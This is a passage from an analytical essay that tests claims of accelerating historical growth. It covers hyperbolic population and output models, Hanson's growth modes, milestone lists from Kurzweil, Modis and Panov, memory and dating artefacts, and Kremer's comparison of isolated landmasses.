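$$T = \frac{1}{0.55 \times 0.036} \approx 50 \text{ years,}$$

or roughly 2069. Roodman's median is only 28 years after 2019. The main reason for the difference is that his model infers growth from the size of the economy and ignores how fast it has lately been growing. For infinity to be 28 years away, the simple formula needs growth of about 6.5% a year, nearly twice the actual rate.

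Even the 50-year figure depends on acceleration resuming immediately. Growth would have to reach nearly 6% a year by 2038 to stay on that path.

Roodman also tested the model on data not used to fit it. He fitted it to the record up to 1700, simulated many paths to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He then added the 1820 figure to the data and did the same for 1870, and so on. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, but all four results since 1990 were at low percentiles.

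If the model were right, any given run of three results would all land above the 90th percentile only about once in 1,000 times. The 14 results contain 12 runs of three, but the chance of seeing at least one that high is still only about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model isn't flexible enough to accommodate the Industrial Revolution. The model fails this test, which is better evidence about whether growth was smooth than the model's impressive long-run fit on a chart.

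### When growth left the curve

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the long acceleration ended around 1960. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. Until about 1960, the doubling times had been shrinking towards zero, which they seemed set to reach in the early twenty-first century. His explanation follows Kremer's mechanism. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, some of whom had new ideas. Industrial societies increasingly turned extra output into machines and higher incomes instead, so less of it went to supporting more people who could have new ideas.

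One reader objected that Alexander's chart measured time backwards from 2020, and that a later reference year would make the recent points look much closer to the line. This is a fair criticism of the chart, but the same break had appeared when Christiano plotted doubling times against the size of the economy, which requires no reference year.

The date is less certain. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Open Philanthropy, but population didn't fall noticeably behind von Foerster's forecast until the 1990s. The two dates are compatible because a growth rate can stop rising decades before the resulting shortfall becomes large. For population, the late 1960s is probably a better date than 1960.

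Falling birth rates can't be the whole explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. Ideas come mostly from researchers, and American research effort has grown much faster than the population. If growth depended only on the number of people looking for ideas, it should have kept accelerating. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found is probably part of the explanation.

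The recent pause in acceleration is stronger evidence against the smooth curve than its length in years suggests. Defenders of the curve can say that 50 or 60 years is short in a 10,000-year record, and Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation. But in this model, acceleration depends on how many times the economy doubles, not on how many years pass. With a $B$ of 0.55, growth should become about 46% faster with each doubling. The doubling between 2000 and 2019 alone should therefore have raised growth by nearly half, but growth did not rise by anything close to that.

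### Hanson's jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes world output as the sum of several parts that each grow exponentially, rather than assuming that the growth rate rises continuously. Suppose one sector makes up a millionth of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while the rest barely grows. The small sector needs 20 doublings, or 300 years, to catch up. For most of that time its growth would barely show in the total, and then the growth rate of the whole economy would appear to jump.

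His three main growth modes are hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of roughly 250,000, 900 and 15 years. Farming was therefore about 280 times as fast as hunting, and industry was 60 times as fast as farming. If a further mode sped things up by a similar factor, the new doubling time would be between

$$\frac{15}{280} \text{ years} \approx 20 \text{ days} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{15}{60} \text{ years} = 3 \text{ months.}$$

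This forecast is startling, but its range reflects only two ratios and depends on how we count the modes. To fit the data well, Hanson's sum needs a fourth part with a doubling time of 58 years. This part is the largest from 1730 to 1903 and has no obvious interpretation. If we count it as a separate mode, his sample values for the next doubling time range from about 0.05 to 4 years.

Hanson prefers a version that allows gradual transitions, which removes the extra mode and implies that output will next double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But that version gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, and attributes the slower growth we see to an unfinished transition. The forecast comes from multiplying that 12% rate, which world output has never sustained for long. Output doubled only once between 2000 and 2019.

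The timing is even less reliable. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did, the preferred version puts the arrival of the next mode in 1976 or 1996. The simple sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode sets the number of doublings.

Hanson's curves fit the past much better than a hyperbola does. His simple sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004. But this doesn't show that the jumps were real, because the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, and a more flexible curve should fit better.

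### Was there only one transition?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration. He agrees that growth rose enormously in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he finds almost nothing in the premodern data to suggest that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

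His most damaging finding is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. These precise-looking figures may therefore contain very little independent evidence. This also weakens the evidence for the apparent jump with farming in the table above, since the rows that fit Kremer's rule worst come from this period.

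Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that economists had mostly ignored, and judged the better-grounded series to be weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. When he fitted the growth equation to population before 1700, he got a range for $B$ of about $-0.2$ to 0.5. Zero, which means exponential growth, is well inside that range. He adds that the data are too poor for this result to prove much either.

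He argues that farming and industrial economies differ in kind. Most people in farming societies worked on the land, depended on plants and animals for energy, and had no schooling. Organised research hardly existed. In one account he cites, by the economic historian Robert Allen, growing trade raised English wages. High wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and these inventions eventually led to systematic research. In this account, industrial growth came from an unusual set of circumstances and not simply from a larger population.

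In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano accepts much of the criticism of the data. In Kremer's table, population growth appears to accelerate, from an average of about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500. The acceleration disappears if the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times as large, because the earlier rate becomes 0.042% and the later one 0.034%. An error of this size is plausible, since one dataset that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at 75% either way.

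Christiano thinks discarding these figures should leave us more uncertain, not more confident in a few jumps. A model with three separate exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so he would want stronger evidence for it. He also argues that people take the jumps seriously mainly because "the agricultural revolution" and "the Industrial Revolution" are familiar stories. In the data after 1500, which are better, he sees continuous acceleration rather than a clean switch from one constant rate to another.

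On the last point, Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration while it was under way. That seems right, so we can't use the best data to decide between the two views. Christiano accepts that the move from gathering food to producing it could have caused a real jump, because food production could grow steadily while the supply of wild food could not.

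Roodman raised a different objection: Garfinkel mostly tests whether $B$ equals 1, but an explosion requires only that $B$ is above 0. Evidence against 1 is therefore not necessarily evidence against acceleration, and Roodman's own estimate is about half of Kremer's proportional value. He also complained that most writers in this debate say a curve fits "better" without specifying what kinds of error it allows, although any curve fits if the error term is flexible enough.

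But Roodman grants that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be over. He points out that a history of episodes doesn't necessarily imply a calmer future. In Hanson's next growth mode, output would double in weeks, and another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to minutes or hours.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the future than about the past. Christiano concludes from history only that another acceleration might happen, and that forecasters shouldn't treat steady growth as the natural state. Garfinkel thinks there is less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbola suggests. On the evidence, he is right that nobody has shown that growth accelerated smoothly before 1500. None of these objections undermines the weaker claim that growth was faster among farmers than among foragers and is much faster still today.

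### A late surge with no trigger

Growth can also rise suddenly without a sudden cause. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume that people make new goods by combining or modifying existing ones. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of goods, so the same process can produce a very long period of slow change followed by a surge.

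A simplified version with only pairs shows how this works. If there are $M$ tools, there are $M(M-1)/2$ possible pairs. Suppose that each year, each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a useful new tool. The number of tools then grows by

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = 0.0001 \times \frac{M(M-1)}{2}.$$

Ten tools make 45 pairs, so a new tool appears only about once every 220 years. There are 20 tools after about 1,080 years, 190 after 2,000 years, and about 2,800 a century later. A historian would see a revolution around year 2,000 and might search for its cause, although the chance of success per pair never changed.

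For large $M$, this is almost the smooth model with $B = 1$. If people can also combine three or more things at once, the surge is even steeper. The combinatorial model therefore gives another reason for super-exponential growth that doesn't depend on population. It also weakens the argument that something special must have happened in eighteenth-century Britain.

However, we can put the surge in almost any century by choosing a different chance of success, so the model is better at explaining why a surge could happen than when. People also have to try the combinations, and most are useless. A society with a million tools has about 500 billion pairs, far more than its inventors could test. That limit might explain why growth stopped accelerating, but then the number of researchers matters again.

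### The wrong revolutions

The jumps in the economic record, if they are real, are farming and industry, not writing, printing or computing. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.069% a year in the millennium in which writing appeared, then by 0.066% and 0.062% a year in the next two. Growth rose slightly, from 0.19% a year in the century before Gutenberg to 0.25% in the century after. But Europe was also recovering from the Black Death, new crops were arriving from the Americas, and growth stopped between 1600 and 1650.

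Population growth rose after the first electronic computers appeared, from 1.3% a year in the 1940s to 2.0% in the 1960s. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies are much more likely causes than a few thousand early computers. As computers spread, population growth fell and output growth did not accelerate.

Language is harder to judge because it predates the more usable data. Roodman dates it to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and starts his preferred series well after that, so his fit assumes the importance of language without testing it.

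Hanson offers one possible link between the economic jumps and intellectual progress. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He tentatively suggests that networks of specialists sharing knowledge were the fast-growing sector that later became the industrial mode. If so, printing was necessary for the change, but the speed-up came from organised science three centuries after Gutenberg.

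The smooth curve doesn't support the sequence of language, writing, printing and computing either. On Roodman's chart, even farming and industry shrink to small ripples around a long trend, and the size of the whole system drives growth. Someone could accept that curve and still have no reason to single out those four as the steps that made progress faster.

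## Testing whether the shrinking gaps come from how events are chosen and dated

The best-known version of the argument uses lists of turning points instead of population or output. Its supporters measure the time from each turning point to the next and find that the gaps shrink towards zero at a date not far ahead. But people who remember recent events better than old ones would produce such a list even if history had never sped up.

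### Lists with shrinking gaps

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil charted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. According to his source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from more than a billion years to a few decades. Kurzweil expects a "Singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, in 2045.

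An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose the events himself. Another of his charts partly avoids this problem by using milestones from the physicist Theodore Modis, who combined other people's lists. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he pooled 302 events from 15 lists, looked for dates around which they clustered, and turned each cluster into one milestone, which gave him 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet. One of his sources was a biology professor's class assignment. Modis acknowledges that only 12 of the lists were independent, that he added the dates to one list himself, and that another list consisted of his own guesses.

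The milestones are also labelled inconsistently. Modis's 2012 table puts the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) has a version of the table with these two dates swapped. The swap doesn't change the curve, which depends only on the dates, so a good fit is very weak evidence of which inventions mattered.

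Modis then converted the gaps into amounts of change. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all milestones are about equally important. This means that

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{a constant}}{\text{years to the next milestone}}.$$

Modis treats shrinking gaps as growing change by definition and does not measure change separately. When he extended the trend as an exponential in the number of milestones, it predicted new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. That forecast has clearly failed, since developments as important as the steam engine did not arrive every week in 2022. An S-curve fitted the past slightly better and put the next milestone in 2033. Modis prefers the S-curve and rejects Kurzweil's Singularity.

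The astronomer Gerald Hawkins had published dated forecasts much earlier, in *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983). A "mindstep" is an irreversible change in how people understand their place in the universe. *May Day Magic*, Matthews's editorial about the book, gives the past dates as 35,000 BC, 3000 BC, AD 150, 1543 and 1926. Hawkins expected more mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, with the series reaching its limit in 2053. Each predicted wait is about a quarter as long as the one before. The past waits were much less regular, shrinking by factors of roughly 10, 2.3 and 3.6. Hawkins didn't specify what the future mindsteps would be, so although someone could match the 2021 date to recent progress in AI, it is hard to say what would have shown the forecast to be wrong.

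The same pattern appears in the history of information technology alone. In the essay *The Library in the New Age*, Darnton (2008), a historian of books, counts 4,300 years from writing to the codex (a book with pages instead of a scroll), 1,150 from the codex to movable type, and 524 from movable type to the internet. Search engines followed after 19 years, and Google's method of ranking results seven years later. Darnton warns that arranging the facts this way leads to "an excessively dramatic conclusion", and that historians often play such tricks.

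Darnton's last two steps are refinements of a single technology. He mentions that the codex eventually gained spaces between words, chapters, tables of contents and indexes. If he had counted refinements of that size throughout, the early gaps would have been much shorter.

### One event for each power of ten

Suppose one notable event happened every ten years for the past 100,000 years. Nobody can remember 10,000 events, so a list maker picks one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from ten. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so events seem to become more frequent toward the present even though their rate never changed.

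Someone making a list in 1500 with the same habit would have chosen events from 98,500 BC, 8500 BC, AD 500, 1400 and 1490. The gaps would have been identical, and history would have seemed to be converging on 1500.

If we use the 50,000-year date for modern cognition, language, writing, printing and computing appeared about 50,000, 5,300, 580 and 80 years before 2026. Each is between seven and ten times closer to the present than the one before. This is uncomfortably close to the pattern we would expect if someone had chosen one important information technology for each power of ten in years before the present.

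A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), gives the general version. If an event happened $t$ years ago and the next is $r$ times closer to the present, the gap between them is

$$t - \frac{t}{r} = t\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

With a fixed $r$, each gap is the same fraction of the time before the present, which produces the straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The post argues that list makers want to cover a very long period and still include events their readers care about, so they spread their choices evenly over a logarithmic timeline. Someone in 1600 could have named many great events of the previous century that we now reduce to "the Reformation". On linear scales, a straight line through Modis's data explains about 70% of the variation in the gaps.

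Part of the chart's shape is guaranteed whatever happened in history. Each gap on it lies between two past events, so it can't be longer than the time from the earlier event to the present. An event from 100 years ago, for example, can't have a 1,000-year gap after it. The points therefore have to come down as they approach the present.

In some lists, the gaps shrink by an almost constant factor. *Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* (LePoire, 2019) places six transitions about 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago. LePoire proposes a real process, in which each way of life solves the problems of the last one and then reaches its own limits. That could be true, but the dates would look the same if he had divided a logarithmic timeline into equal parts.

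### Schmidhuber's doubts and the replies

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber lists historical events whose gaps shrink toward 2040, then gives reasons to distrust the list. He counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. He places the start of modern humans' spread from Africa 512 lifetimes back (about 41,000 years), agriculture 128, writing 64, Chinese printing 16, European printing eight, and the first commercial computers one lifetime back. He allows each date an error of about 10%.

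Schmidhuber says he was born in 1963 and would very much like to witness the convergence, which might lead him to see patterns that suit him. He also notes that the historians Kurzweil relies on are all contemporary. A historian in 1525 might have started with European printing in about 1444, added the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540.

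He suggests that people give equal space in memory to periods that double in length as they recede. Events two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as events four to eight lifetimes ago. If so, every generation would feel that history was speeding up, and prophets would always be announcing that the end was near.

Modis nearly concedes the point in an afterthought to his chapter. Playing devil's advocate, he writes that fading memory alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and Modis wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

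Kurzweil's replies are mostly about forecasting. Kevin Drum noted in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil answered that extending such a chart isn't valid and that he meant it only to show past acceleration. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil adds that he compares the Singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, and not to a point where anything becomes infinite.

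He is right that a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't extend into the future. But selective memory could have produced the part of the line in the past, and these replies don't address that. The memory explanation also predicts Drum's absurd result, because on a chart like this the gaps near the reader's own date are tiny, whatever that date is.

### Why two independent lists agree

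The best defence of the lists comes from Korotayev, who compares Modis's milestones with those of the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Neither man knew about the other's work, and they shared no sources, with Modis using works in English and Panov mostly Russian ones. Korotayev's version of Modis's list has 27 entries and Panov's has 20, but only one entry has roughly the same name and date in both.

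Yet Korotayev found almost the same curve for Modis's milestones as for Panov's. If $x$ is the number of years left before the curve becomes infinite, the rate is about $2.05/x$ milestones per year for Modis and $1.89/x$ for Panov. The curves become infinite in 2029 and 2027, respectively, and each explains about 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev concludes that evolution and history have followed a simple mathematical law for billions of years. He doesn't expect the rate of change to become infinite, though, and thinks the date more likely marks when change begins to slow.

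The agreement is less surprising than it looks. Suppose events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each half as far from the end date as the one before. An event $x$ years before that date is followed by a gap of $x/2$ years, so the rate is $2/x$, which is approximately Korotayev's formula. Two people with the same sense of how many old events to include would get the same formula from different events. They would also get similar end dates, because both compiled their lists within a few years of 2000.

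The fit is nearly perfect partly because both the dates and the rates vary by a factor of many millions. Even if the dates were scattered at random along a logarithmic scale of that length, the curve would typically explain about 97% of the variation. Modis also found his clusters using time intervals that widen logarithmically into the past, which tends to space the clusters evenly on that scale.

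Panov's dates are just as regular, so Modis's procedure can't be the whole explanation. However, several of Panov's early milestones are boundaries between geological eras and periods. Geologists divide recent time more finely, partly because younger rocks have survived better.

Korotayev's strongest evidence is that von Foerster's population curve has the same shape as the curve fitted to the lists of events, and goes to infinity at almost the same date. Population figures don't depend on anyone's opinion about which events were important, so even with their errors they are better evidence of acceleration than the lists. But they don't show that the lists measure anything real.

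### Short intervals give higher rates

Even an unbiased record can make recent change look too fast, because measured rates depend on the length of time between measurements. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of objects such as arrowheads, pots, clay pipes and houses. (He is the same Perreault who later counted toolmaking steps.) If an average dimension goes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ over a time $\Delta t$, the rate is

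$$\frac{|\ln x_2 - \ln x_1|}{\Delta t}.$$

A typical dimension changed by about 2.2% over one year and by about 42% over 1,000 years. The 1,000-year change averages only about 0.035% a year, so the one-year rate is 63 times as high. If the one-year rate had continued in one direction for 1,000 years, an arrowhead would have become more than three billion times as long.

Real objects don't do this because their dimensions go up and down, so many of the changes cancel out over a long interval. Function also limits how far the dimensions can change, since an arrowhead that gets too large stops being useful.

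This matters for the long-run record because older measurements are usually further apart. Perreault found that rates fall by about 44% for each tenfold increase in age and by about 75% for each tenfold increase in the interval between measurements. Interval length alone could therefore explain the whole decline with age if intervals were typically 2.6 times longer whenever the age was ten times greater. Perreault claims only that interval length explains "at least in part" why recent change appears faster. He modelled age and interval separately, so his results don't show how much acceleration would remain after correcting for interval length.

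Errors can produce a similar pattern without any real change. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) studied biological data in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, but the arithmetic also applies to pots. Suppose an archaeologist mismeasures the thickness of a pot's wall by one millimetre. Over ten years, this error looks like a change of 0.1 millimetres a year, while over 1,000 years it looks like 0.001. The same error looks like faster change over the shorter interval because it is divided by fewer years.

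To see how much this matters, O'Meara and Beaulieu shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals and divided each amount by its new interval. This removes any real connection between change and time. In their largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, while models fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. The difference is statistically significant, but nearly all of the apparent speed-up over short intervals would have appeared without any such connection.

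The interval effect doesn't undermine every measurement of progress. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* illustrates that a process that keeps moving in one direction gives stable rates over short and long intervals. The cost of computation is close to this case, so its rapid fall since the 1940s is not an illusion created by the interval effect. Population is a more mixed case because a long average includes plagues and famines as well as good years. Such an average gives a fair account of total growth but hides the fastest decades, so comparing the peak growth of 1968 with the average for an ancient millennium would exaggerate the difference.

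### Checks that could tell a trend from an artefact

The most useful check would be to collect lists that people compiled centuries ago. If history is converging on a date in this century, those lists should converge on the same date, but if the pattern comes from memory, each should converge on a date close to when it was made.

A scholar in 1500 who used Modis's standard for milestones should have found only one in the previous nine centuries. In Modis's list, the last four gaps before the Renaissance milestone of about 1461 are roughly 6,100, 2,500, 1,000 and 900 years. If real scholars of the time named several milestones from their own lifetimes, that would be strong evidence for the memory explanation. Schmidhuber's example of someone doing this, a historian in 1525, is imaginary.

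An early example is *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which the American historian Henry Adams wrote in 1909. Adams dated the mechanical age from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years. Borrowing loosely from physics, he set the length of each later phase, in years, to the square root of the length of the one before, which gave about 17 and a half years and then about four. He calculated that human thought would reach its limit in 1921.

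| List | When compiled | Where the gaps converge |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 |
| Hawkins | 1983 | 2053 |
| Modis, exponential version | About 2000 | About 2022 |
| Panov, as fitted by Korotayev | About 2003 | 2027 |
| Schmidhuber | About 2006 | 2040 |

Every date falls within about 70 years of the list that produced it, as the memory explanation predicts. But four of the five lists come from a period of less than 25 years, which is too short to tell a fixed date from a moving one. Adams's case is also weak because it depends on one phase and an arbitrary rule. He noted that if the mechanical age lasted another century, the end would move to about 2025.

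Researchers can also set a rule for what counts before they look at the dates. Paige and Perreault came close to this by counting toolmaking steps, as did Nordhaus by measuring the cost of a calculation, so the objection about memory does little to undermine the accelerations they found. But each study covers one kind of technology, and neither provides a common scale for comparing language with printing.

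Counting milestones in equal time windows tests whether the crowding comes only from using unequal intervals. In Modis's list, the most recent 1,000 years contain five milestones, and the four millennia before that contain one, one, none and one. The crowding remains, so unequal intervals aren't its only cause. But if the list makers left out more of the older events, equal windows can't correct for that. Some of the crowding may also be real. Before writing the "Special Present" post, its author had attributed the crowding of the last 2,000 years to population growth, much as Kremer would.

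Finally, a fair count has to allow for lost evidence. If half of all traces vanished every 1,000 years, inventions that arrived at a constant rate would seem 32 times as common today as 5,000 years ago. Archaeologists can partly correct for this by comparing the number of finds with the number of sites they have excavated from each period. Lost evidence doesn't explain well why changes as large as farming are rare, because such changes left traces almost everywhere. It explains much better why the period before farming seems slow, because people then made many of their tools from wood, hide and string, which rarely survive.

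## Judging how much a single history can show

Even if historians could remove every distortion of memory and dating, and the gaps between language, writing, printing and computing still shrank, they would have only one series of four events. Each event depended on the one before, since people had to write before they could print, and historians can't rerun the series to check the result. They would therefore learn very little about whether such series generally accelerate, just as a doctor who sees one patient recover faster from each of four illnesses learns very little about patients in general.

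The philosopher Karl Popper objected on these grounds to supposed laws of history. Farnam Street quotes his view that a society evolves only once, so a description of the process is "not a law, but only a single historical statement". His main argument, as *Historical Laws* summarises it, was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can scientifically predict that growth. This argument is less convincing about the pace of progress than about its content. Nobody in 1971 could have described the chips of 2014, but a forecast that transistor counts would keep doubling every two years would have been fairly accurate.

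### How likely are shrinking gaps?

Four advances have three gaps between them. If there were no trend, all six possible orders of those gaps would be equally likely, and only one runs from longest to shortest:

$$\frac{1}{3!} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The fair figure is one in six, which excludes AI because the argument is supposed to establish that AI belongs in the series. Including AI as a fifth advance would give four gaps and lower the chance to $1/4!$, or one in 24.

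Someone defending the sequence could reply that the gaps do more than shrink. With the 50,000-year date for modern cognition, each gap is over nine times as long as the next. If advances arrived at random at a constant average rate, the chance that each of three gaps would be at least $r$ times as long as the next is

$$\frac{1}{(1+r)(1+r+r^2)}.$$

This probability is one in six when $r$ is 1, but one in 910 when $r$ is 9. So luck would be a poor explanation if someone had chosen the four advances before looking at their dates.

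The choice of which advances to list can create an appearance of acceleration. Suppose history contains ten equally important advances at random dates. There are 210 ways to pick four of them, and on average 35 of those lists have shrinking gaps. Even ten evenly spaced advances contain 14 such lists. One consists of the first, fifth, eighth and tenth, with gaps of four, three and two. Adding a single advance to the real list can also break its pattern. The alphabet dates from around 1800 BC, about 1,500 years after writing and more than 3,000 years before European printing, so if it is included, the gaps no longer shrink at every step.

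### Fewer observations than there seem to be

A result from population records can depend largely on one interval, even though the records appear to offer far more data than four dates. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel found that larger populations grew significantly faster through most of the premodern record when he gave longer intervals more weight. That result came mainly from the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that interval, the link between population size and growth was not significant until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

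The main datasets also share sources. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison relied heavily on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for population before 1500, and DeLong built his output series on Kremer's population figures. Kremer's main source was the same atlas, so agreement among the three datasets is weak evidence that they are accurate.

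Sources can differ enormously. Kremer's main series puts world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, but an older series by Edward Deevey, included in Kremer's appendix, puts it at 86.5 million. In Deevey's series, population growth then slowed to less than a sixth of its previous rate for the next 4,000 years. Kremer still finds that growth rises with population in Deevey's data and in two other series. So the overall pattern holds in all of these series, but the timing of any early acceleration is close to guesswork.

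### Landmasses cut off by the sea

The best substitute for rerunning history is to compare places that lost contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If the regions began with the same technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest region had the most potential inventors. It should therefore have progressed fastest and ended up the most densely populated.

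In his model, population density after $t$ years is

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1/d_0 - kTt},$$

where $d_0$ is the starting density, $T$ is land area and $k$ depends on how inventive people are. Kremer set $k$ so that the Old World would reach its actual density in 1500, then calculated what the other regions should have had.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | Actual density (per km²) | Model's density |
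|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

Technology followed the same order as initial population. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a one in 24 chance of falling in this order. Including Flinders lowers the chance to one in 120.

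The model predicts the order of the population densities better than their sizes. It gives the Americas under a sixth of their actual density, even though Kremer's population figure for them is already at the low end of published estimates. With the value of $k$ in the table, it also implies that Old World population was growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, more than five times the world's actual rate over the next century, and would have become infinite in about 1573. Kremer acknowledges that the calibration needs a higher $k$ than his long-run data suggest. He calls his assumptions "heroic" and thinks that differences in land quality or a low estimate of the starting population could partly explain the discrepancy.

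Geography could produce the same ranking without any effect of population on invention. A larger landmass tends to have more kinds of plants and animals, and so more that people can domesticate. The Old World had wheat, barley, rice, cattle, sheep and horses, whereas Australia had very few suitable species. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, follows the geographer Jared Diamond in arguing that development rose fastest after the Ice Age in a band of "Lucky Latitudes", roughly 20 to 35 degrees north in the Old World. The odds of one in 24 are evidence against pure chance, but they don't show whether more inventors or better crops explain the ranking.

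Tasmania is the hardest case to explain by crops alone, because people there lost technology, such as bone tools. In Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, Diamond describes the island's 10,000-year isolation as the longest known for any society. Henrich argued that technology was lost because the population was too small. It was about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). If he was right, tiny populations lose knowledge, but it doesn't follow that each doubling of a large population speeds up progress.

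Densities in a single year also show only how far each region had got, not whether its progress had sped up. The Americas do offer some evidence about the order of events, since people there also took up farming, built cities and invented writing. But they had no printing by 1500, so we can't use them to test the part of the sequence where the gaps are supposed to become short.

### Regional population records

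Population series for separate regions come closer to testing acceleration itself. Kremer found that growth rose with population in Europe, China and India when he analysed each from 200 BC to 1975. A single modern jump could produce much of that result. He replies that the link was already statistically significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industrialisation affected their populations. His Chinese figures look like this:

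| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 BC–AD 200 | 42 to 63 | 0.10% |
| 200–1000 | 63 to 66 | 0.01% |
| 1000–1200 | 66 to 115 | 0.28% |
| 1200–1400 | 115 to 81 | −0.18% |
| 1400–1600 | 81 to 160 | 0.34% |
| 1600–1800 | 160 to 330 | 0.36% |

Comparing one peak with the next removes some of the noise. Growth averaged 0.06% a year between the peaks in the years 200 and 1200, 0.08% from then until 1600, and 0.40% from 1600 to 1850. Growth did accelerate, but nearly all of the increase came in the last period. Christiano thinks the Chinese series is the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that should count as evidence by itself, and that continuous acceleration fits it well after allowing for noise.

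Garfinkel attributes the late surge in China's population largely to wider markets and to American crops, such as maize and potatoes, that farmers could grow on poor land. He cites estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by about a quarter. If those estimates are even roughly right, China's population growth accelerated without a matching acceleration in technology.

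Europe is not an independent check on China either, because both populations fell between 200 and 600, suffered disasters in the thirteenth or fourteenth century, and later adopted the same American crops.

For earlier periods, archaeologists can estimate population by counting radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal and bone, so the number of dated remains from each century is a rough measure of population, after correcting for material that has decayed. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by about 0.041% a year, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate. Zahid and his co-authors conclude that farming did not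 speed up long-run population growth, and suggest that global climate or human biology determined the growth rate.

This conflicts with both sides of the growth debate, since Kremer claims that growth rises with population and Hanson claims that it jumped at the start of farming. It doesn't rule out an earlier acceleration, because growth can't have stayed at 0.04% for very long. At that rate, a population of a billion in 1800 implies only about two people 50,000 years ago. If growth rose everywhere when the climate warmed, though, the regions were responding to one shared event, and their similar curves would provide little more evidence than a single curve.

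Zahid and colleagues also show how sensitive these rates are to fertility. In their calculation, 4.11 births per woman produce growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 produce 0.08%. A 1% rise in fertility could therefore double the growth rate without any new technology.

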